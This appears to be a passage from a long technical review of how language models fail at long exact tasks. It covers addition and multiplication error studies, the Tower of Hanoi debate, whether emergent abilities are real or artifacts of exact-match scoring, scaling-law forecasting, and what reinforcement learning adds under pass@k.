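| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

If errors occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5's horizon at 50% success would be about 6,800 words. These numbers are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials for each of the leading models. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, since the companies trained these models differently.

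Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so in principle a single forward pass could do it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe is outside TC0. Without written steps, the models could not multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again helped considerably.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on a longer chain of dependent steps. The model had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. It could reason in writing and use tools for the arithmetic, but it had to copy four large numbers correctly from one tool call to the next 196 times in a row, and a single wrong digit would make the final code wrong.

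With one provider of the model, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were right. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75% per step over a chain of 196 steps. Another 71 runs never produced a code because they went in circles, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers abandoned. The model succeeded at this task only when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Dropping old reasoning may have helped with the running sum, where the model doesn't need it because the conversation already shows the latest total.

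Some of the errors in this experiment were systematic. MD5 has 64 rounds, and seven of the long runs, all of which failed, skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. Independent errors would almost never produce the same eight-round gap seven times.

Models from late 2026 still lose accuracy on longer tasks, at least in one quite different setting. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 working inside a coding tool, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less when it too worked inside a coding tool. Building such a scene takes physical judgment as well as exact execution, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the models can follow a simple rule.

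### A perfect count that depended on its surroundings

A model can complete thousands of steps without an error and still not follow the rule reliably. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B 400 records, one at a time, without letting it use reasoning or tools. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

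The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. By the rule of three, this puts the error rate below about 0.04% for records presented this way. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The effect on the sums was much smaller and may have been zero.

Serval also changed one of the model's earlier counts to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

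The model was therefore continuing a sequence of numbers, which gives the same answers as counting records until something disturbs the sequence. It also got worse at spotting duplicates during a run, even without a disturbance. In the second half, it missed more repeats of codes it had last seen long before and reported more new codes as duplicates. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors in spotting duplicates than the 8-billion version.

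### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) is the most detailed recent test of addition in large models. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3 27B. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers generated 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked each model for the sum, telling it to write only the answer. They do not specify whether the models could reason privately first.

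Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without tools, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it still made errors when it did not use the code or miscopied the result.

Most of the mistakes were misalignments or wrong carries. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456 the right answer is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a wrong carry, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 11 + 19, it might begin the answer with a 2 instead of a 3. Together, these errors made up 62.9% of the wrong answers from GPT-5, 87.9% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned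 the numbers.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three from the left, so 1,234,567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. At other lengths the last group is shorter, which apparently makes the groups harder for GPT-5 to line up. Someone using the schoolbook rule would have no reason to do better at 60 digits than at 61.

Models that appear to read digits one at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens are not the main cause of misalignment. Those models typically shifted a number by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted it by three.

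The carry errors looked much more like random slips. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

This is the horizon formula's assumption, applied only to the difficult columns. To test it, Bie and colleagues selected sums, usually about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 borderline columns. For each model, they chose $p$ to match its overall error rate on these sums, then checked whether the formula also predicted how many borderline columns the model got right before its first mistake. The fit was often close, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were more reliable than predicted in the last borderline column.

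*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarizes a plausible explanation for why the errors occur in these columns. Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates a carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 348 + 251, the last two columns each add up to 9, so the estimated carry into the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. This correctly rounds down to no carry, but a little noise could push the estimate above 1 and change the answer from 599 to 699. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit addition cluster near such boundaries and are rare elsewhere.

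On this explanation, the model has nearly the right procedure but does not compute it precisely enough. The Neural GPU, by contrast, failed when a carry had to travel too far. However, Bie and colleagues tested on random sums, which rarely contain long carry chains, so their test could not have detected such a limit.

### Whether scale would remove these errors

Bie and colleagues observe that bigger models generally do better, but all of them make many mistakes on long sums. They infer that "scaling alone is not likely to solve the problem". Their evidence is weak because they compared models at a single point in time. The companies have not published the sizes of most of these models, which also differ in their training and in how they split up digits. A test of scaling would measure how quickly the error rate falls across several sizes of one model.

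The models' failures are also what one would expect if scaling were working but had further to go. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. Leaving misalignments aside, a model that gets 2% of these columns wrong would solve about 67% of such sums. At an error rate of 0.2% it would solve 96%, and at 0.02%, 99.6%.

Their inference is stronger if solving the problem means learning the rule exactly. If larger models only reduce noise, the error rate shrinks but does not reach zero, and they will still get long enough sums wrong. Grouping digits also causes misalignments, and adding parameters does not remove that cause, although a larger model might learn to compensate for it.

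Later results show rapid improvement on a harder operation, though none repeats the test of 100-digit addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a test of four-digit multiplication in which models saw ten solved examples and had to answer without written steps. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, which is 15 wrong answers per thousand, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.7%. Selection effects may have influenced both scores, because the researchers could not start these models' answers for them, as they did for other models. Even so, 98.5% is remarkable for a general-purpose model, since the small networks that Bai and colleagues trained only on this task with standard training reached about 1%.

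In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), models do seven multiplications, five times each. The easiest is 12 × 12 and the hardest is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. The models could write out their working, but it is unclear from the published results whether they had access to tools.

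A perfect score on this test is weak evidence that a model has learned an exact rule. The test used only seven problems, with repeats, and even a perfect score on 35 independent problems would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 8%. Numbers such as 123,456,789 are also common in examples, so their product may well appear in training text. No model passed the hardest problem in May 2025, but the test's answer to it was then slightly wrong because of a rounding error in the software. The author did not rerun the older models, so the improvement on that problem is uncertain.

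Small models remain unreliable at multiplication when they have to answer directly. Bolton and colleagues tested five models, each with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 16,991 multiplications no larger than three digits by four, without written steps or tools. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored highest, while the 2-billion version scored 56.4%, so more parameters did not guarantee better arithmetic even within one model family.

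When the larger Qwen model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers partly on circles, one of which shows whether a number is odd or even. A model could read that circle correctly and still misread the one for the exact digit. But the Llama and Gemma models in the test did not show this pattern, and they were much less accurate.

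### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over long tasks began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The aim is to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $N$ disks, one first moves the top $N-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the other $N-1$ on top of it. If $M(N)$ is the number of moves, then

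$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did well on small puzzles, but that their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around seven to nine disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

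The success rate can fall this suddenly as disks are added even if the model's method doesn't change. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if accuracy per move stays constant, each disk roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles.

The same problem affects a later study by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested newer reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found abrupt drops in accuracy. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of real reasoning. But they also give the formula for compounding errors in the Tower of Hanoi. Under that formula, a model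 that follows the right procedure but occasionally slips would also show an abrupt drop.

Critics also objected to how Shojaee and colleagues set up their test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, calculated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. A 64,000-token limit therefore leaves room for a 12-disk solution, which takes about 41,000 tokens, but not for a 13-disk one. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study counted every such attempt as a failure.

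The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Marcus dismissed the comment for this reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Still, the two objections were correct, and Shojaee and colleagues responded to both in a revised version of their paper by removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

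The main result still held after these changes, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles, including River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and the Tower of Hanoi at sizes that fit easily within the limit. Lawsen suggested that models sometimes stop early because a full answer would be too long. That could explain short answers, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move often came early in the list, typically around move 40 of 255 in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

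Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the rule, but not that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves, since they did not have to run the program. The result is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and solutions are easy to find online.

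### Failure to reason or failure to execute

Sinha and colleagues think the puzzle results show a failure of execution. In their view, the models have the right plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. A test by Shojaee and colleagues seems to support this. When they put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models did no better, as one would expect if they already had the procedure. They repeated the test with a less well-known puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places, to check whether the result was only due to the Tower of Hanoi's familiarity. The procedure did not help there either.

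They interpret the result differently, as a sign that the models cannot reliably follow logical steps. Under either interpretation, the models fall short of exact learning because they do not give the right answer on every input. The interpretations differ on what might help, since a model that already has the rule needs to apply it more reliably, while one that lacks it has to learn something new.

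The position of the mistakes is harder to explain by random slips. If a model made errors at a constant rate and its first mistake came at move 40 on average, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the early moves are no harder in a larger puzzle. Its error rate therefore depended on the size of the puzzle, not only on the number of moves it had made.

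Familiarity may be part of the reason. The same model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare online. This fits Marcus's view that language models do best close to their training data. However, River Crossing also allows more choices at each move, which may also explain some of the gap.

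DeepSeek-R1's errors came from its predictions, not from random choice of tokens. When the researchers made it always choose the most probable token, it solved no eight-disk puzzles, whereas with some randomness it solved 18.2% of them.

*LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, also reports that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. Average accuracy per step can then be misleading. If 99 steps out of 100 are always right and one is right half the time, the average is 99.5%, and the formula predicts 61% success over 100 steps instead of the true 50%. Only improving the hard step would raise this model's success rate.

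Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different account, in which small errors build up. Each time the model attends to earlier tokens, it gives them slightly wrong weights. These errors add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The accuracy $a$ then depends on the length of the task, $c$, and on two numbers that the researchers fit to each model and prompt. One is a noise rate, $r$, and the other, $q$, is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. For $q = 2$, their formula reduces to

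$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this with independent errors, using $r = 0.0001$ and an independent error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 99.99999% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including addition, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning turned on. Their formula fit many of the results very well, while the formula for independent errors did not. Theirs was somewhat off in other cases and failed completely in one. They present it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses, because it predicts a similar drop in accuracy without any change in the model's method.

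The researchers assume from the start that the models follow the right procedure, and a good fit does not prove this. The formula predicts only whether the whole answer is right, so it does not explain why mistakes in larger puzzles come so early. The formula need not conflict with the independent carry errors that Bie and colleagues found, because they looked at sums with a fixed number of borderline columns. The chance of an error could be the same in each of those columns and still be higher in longer sums.

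If errors accumulate in this way, short tests are a poor guide to performance on long tasks. The hypothetical model in the table fails about once in nine million problems at length 25, so it would get a perfect score on almost any test at that length, yet it fails on 78% of problems eight times as long. Reducing the noise would extend the model's reliable range, but more slowly than under the horizon formula. Cutting $r$ to a hundredth of its value would make the range only ten times as long.

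## Whether more compute brings abilities that were absent before

If a language model already applies the right rule and only makes small errors, as Raju and Netrapalli assume, more compute should extend its range gradually. Supporters of scaling often expect more than gradual improvement. Gwern predicted that networks would switch abruptly from storing sums to calculating them, and other researchers have since reported sudden gains in larger models. These researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

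This definition can refer to three things. A test score may jump from near zero to a high value from one model size to the next. A model may solve problems on which earlier models had no measurable chance of success, even over many attempts. Or a larger model may use a new internal procedure, such as a general method for carries instead of a collection of shortcuts. These changes do not always occur together. In modular addition, for example, the general circuit formed long before accuracy on new pairs rose. A new procedure is the most relevant to exact learning, but most of the evidence concerns scores.

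### GPT-3's arithmetic by size

The best-known early example is GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 2,000 random problems per task, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The largest model solved 100% of two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit additions and about 10% of five-digit additions. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time.

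The contrast is sharpest for three-digit sums. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion.

Memorized answers cannot explain much of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in two common wordings and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often lacked a carry, which suggested to them that it was trying to calculate. But a network that relies on shortcuts would also miss carries, so these errors are weak evidence that the model had learned a rule.

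The scores also depended on the prompt. On four-digit sums, the largest model scored 4.0% with no solved examples in the prompt, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. A model that can do a task may therefore score low because it has not recognized the task.

### A catalog of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It counted an ability as emergent if models performed at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. The table lists some of its examples, with training compute measured in arithmetic operations. The last two rows are about writing out steps, which in smaller models worked no better than answering directly.

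| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefit from written steps on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
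| Benefit from written steps on 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Advocates of scaling can point to the Word in Context task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that change, and its score rose sharply between 62 and 540 billion parameters. So even when the largest model yet built fails at a task, researchers cannot assume that larger models of the same kind will also fail.

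The size at which an ability appears is not fixed either. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower it, and this has happened with addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracy on simple addition of 100% for Llama 3 8B, 99% for OLMo 2 7B and 98.5% for Gemma 2 9B, without fine-tuning for arithmetic. All three are smaller than the version of GPT-3 that solved only half of its two-digit sums. The tests differed, but the gap is large. The table's figure of 13 billion parameters therefore reflects how OpenAI trained its models in 2020 rather than the minimum size a network needs to add.

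### How exact match can turn a smooth improvement into a jump

In a widely discussed reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, this probability is $p = e^{-L(N)}$. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ tokens of an answer right is

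$$p^n = e^{-n L(N)}$$

This is the arithmetic behind the horizon formula, applied to the digits of one answer. The table shows the results for a ten-digit answer with one token per digit.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only about 11 percentage points to exact-match accuracy on ten-digit answers, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden, because a model at 50% per digit solves about one problem in a thousand and so has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

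GPT-3's results on three-digit sums fit this explanation fairly well. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Exact-match accuracy rose about 6 points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and 19 points per doubling after that. Per-digit accuracy rose about 19 points per doubling at first, then 13. Much of the apparent jump also comes from the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. These per-digit estimates are rough, because some of the sums have four digits and one GPT-3 token can cover several digits.

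Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. The improvement became smooth when the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match.

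"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that sudden jumps in ability can result from how performance is scored. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that uses 39 main scores, more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one earlier list appeared under just two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option is the most probable. The paper also produced jumps in small image classifiers, whose accuracy per image rose smoothly with size, by counting a success only when the network classified a whole group of images correctly.

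Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that some jumps may be real, and they do not rule out emergent abilities in large models.

### What the choice of score leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer's work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

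Average accuracy over digits can also rise steadily as a network learns the easy digits, even if it makes no progress on the difficult part of the calculation. The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues trained got 81% of individual digits right. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 19% of problems with eight-digit products, but it solved about 1% because it never learned the middle digits.

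The loss on a single answer can improve smoothly while the model's behavior changes qualitatively. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave no significant probability to the right answers. Larger ones identified the question as being about a president but mostly answered "George Washington" both times, and only the largest got both right. The paper also reports smooth improvement in the loss on arithmetic answers, again with distinct phases.

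Smooth scores also have weaknesses. The Brier score, a smooth score that Schaeffer and colleagues used, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. They found that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under this score. But a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5. One that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct option.

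Exact match is the right score when a partly right answer is useless. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not go to the intended person, and a proof with one false step proves nothing, yet both would score well on edit distance. For an ordinary sum, partial credit can make sense, since an error in the last digit may not matter much. But edit distance doesn't measure how much an error matters, because it penalizes a wrong first digit and a wrong last digit equally.

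The rise from 11% to 60% in the table is a real gain for someone who needs ten correct digits, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a new procedure. The loss, or the accuracy on each digit, is a better guide to whether the model is close to succeeding and how much more compute it needs.

### A threshold in training loss

Some jumps in ability seem to remain under smooth scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the results against training loss instead of model size. The results for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for long enough did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

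Performance improved steadily from the start on eight of the question sets. On the other four, all models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Two of these four were math word problems, one set in English and one in Chinese, and the other two were multiple-choice exams covering many subjects. For the exams, the researchers also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This smooth score showed the same threshold.

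This is better evidence for emergence than a jump in exact match. It also means that a developer can reach the threshold for emergence by adding either data or parameters. Du and colleagues point out that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one of the exams, and they attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

The result has limits, though. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the threshold marks only the beginning of learning. The researchers did not apply the smooth scores to the word problems, which are the closest of the four to an algorithmic task. The value of 2.2 also depends on their text and how they split it into tokens. A multiple-choice exam requires a model to connect what it knows to an option, so the threshold might partly reflect learning how to answer such questions.

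### Transitions in small networks

Small networks offer clearer cases, because researchers can train many of them and look inside. Grokking is one example. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given level of difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result does show that a larger network can do something a smaller one cannot, however performance is scored. But GPT-3's arithmetic need not have the same cause. Its smaller versions solved some of the problems, and people could have mistaken a gradual improvement for a sudden one, even if other abilities do appear suddenly.

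In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a sudden change during training. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one letter at a time. At one point early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognizable words, although the loss curve showed no break. This is weak evidence about rules because it concerns spelling in a single small model. Counting correct words also has the same problem as exact match, since a word is correct only if every letter is.

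Whether a network learns a task can also depend on its random seed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some jumps persist in individual runs, which split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, while the average over many runs changes gradually. Suppose every run scores either 5% or 95%, and larger networks succeed more often. As the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90%, the average score rises steadily from 14% to 86%, although no single network scores near 50%.

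This could make a single series of models misleading, because a company usually trains only one very large model of each size. A lucky run may look like a threshold, and an unlucky one like a limit. The size threshold for arithmetic expressions could be the result of a lucky run. In the Neural GPU experiments by Price and colleagues, greater width moderately raised the share of successful runs, which looks much more like a change in odds than a sudden new ability.

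### Emergence as a new internal procedure

Krakauer and colleagues think the debate about jumps uses the wrong definition of emergence. In physics, emergence means that a system has organized itself in a way that allows a simpler description. For example, one can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking every molecule, and this requires no sudden change. By analogy, they would say that an ability emerges in a language model only if the model succeeds at a task and has formed new, compact internal representations that explain the success. They consider a sudden rise in accuracy neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

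Under this definition, the modular addition circuit is a good candidate for emergence, because a sum of five cosines describes most of what the network does. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of two sizes of Llama model gives less support, since both seemed to rely on many separate heuristics. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) compared how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of different lengths. The researchers expected a model that adds well to have learned a general rule, but found that this one had not. If a model's procedure can vary with problem length, a high score at one length gives little information about its procedure at another.

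Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over scores misses the point, because a neural network's abilities belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the behavior of individual neurons. This may be true, but by that standard almost every learned ability is emergent, including his example of recognizing cats. The standard therefore doesn't help distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that relies on shortcuts.

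### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

If abilities appear suddenly, experiments on small models might give no warning of them. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with scaling laws that allow the slope to change. In the simplest version of such a law, the error $y$ depends on the scale $x$ as

$$y = b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x^{c_1}}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-f}$$

On logarithmic axes, this curve has a slope of $-c_0$ at small scales and $-(c_0 + c_1)$ at large ones. The slope changes where $x^{c_1} = d$, which is called a break, and a smaller $f$ makes the break sharper. An emergent ability corresponds to a $c_0$ near zero, so the error stays flat before the break and falls afterwards.

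The formula also shows why sharp breaks are hard to predict. Let $c_0 = 0$, $c_1 = 1$ and $f = 0.2$. At a tenth of the scale of the break, the error has fallen by only two parts in a million, which no realistic experiment could detect. At half the scale of the break it has fallen by 0.6%, and at ten times the scale of the break it is down to a tenth of its original value. With a gentler break, $f = 1$, the error would have fallen by 9% at a tenth of the scale of the break, which careful measurements could detect.

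Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this formula to several quantities at once, such as parameters, data and training steps. Among the formulas they compared, theirs gave the best predictions at larger scales on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks. They also studied a version of parity in which the answer depends on 4 hidden bits out of 40. Networks trained on this task make no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The formula predicted their later improvement accurately, but only when it was fitted to some data from close enough to the break. It needed such data even in a simulation without noise.

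These forecasts were also accurate only because they used averages over more than 100 seeds. Training a large language model that many times would take too much compute, and the result of a single run may be unpredictable even when the average is predictable.

Another approach is to make the ability appear earlier. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task lets smaller models rise above chance on it. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, then extrapolated to zero data to estimate when a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted the results of models trained with up to four times as much compute. This gives developers useful warning, but a factor of four is small compared with the growth in compute between generations of models. The method also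 predicts only when performance rises above chance, not when it becomes exact.

The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues suggests a simpler way to forecast accuracy on long answers, which is to extrapolate the accuracy of each digit and multiply the results. This should work if accuracy on every digit is already improving in the small models. It would have failed on Bai's network, where accuracy on the middle digits showed no improvement.

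### Attempts, chances and reinforcement learning

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. In this stage, which usually follows training to predict text, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, its average over $m$ problems is

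$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Number of attempts | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

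The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the original model overtakes it at about 24 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this kind of crossover in real models, comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models caught up and often solved more with many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and had sometimes reduced the range of problems a model could solve.

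One possible objection is that the correct answers were lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. However, Yue and colleagues checked some of the written solutions by hand and found valid reasoning, and guessing cannot explain success at programming. Their results are therefore good evidence about the training runs they tested, but they cannot show what longer or more varied training would do.

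*ProRL* (2025), an Nvidia study, tested longer training by running a model with 1.5 billion parameters through more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model reliably succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics problems the trained model showed little or no advantage at large $k$. The starting model had already learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so it may have had abilities that it rarely used.

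DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems from 2025, tests the question more directly. Its designers chose families of problems that a model never solved in many attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning then has almost nothing to learn from. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and makes a thousand attempts per round, it will succeed about once in a thousand rounds. The researchers therefore began by rewarding programs that passed some of the tests, and later rewarded only complete solutions. On some families, the success rate stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost 100%.

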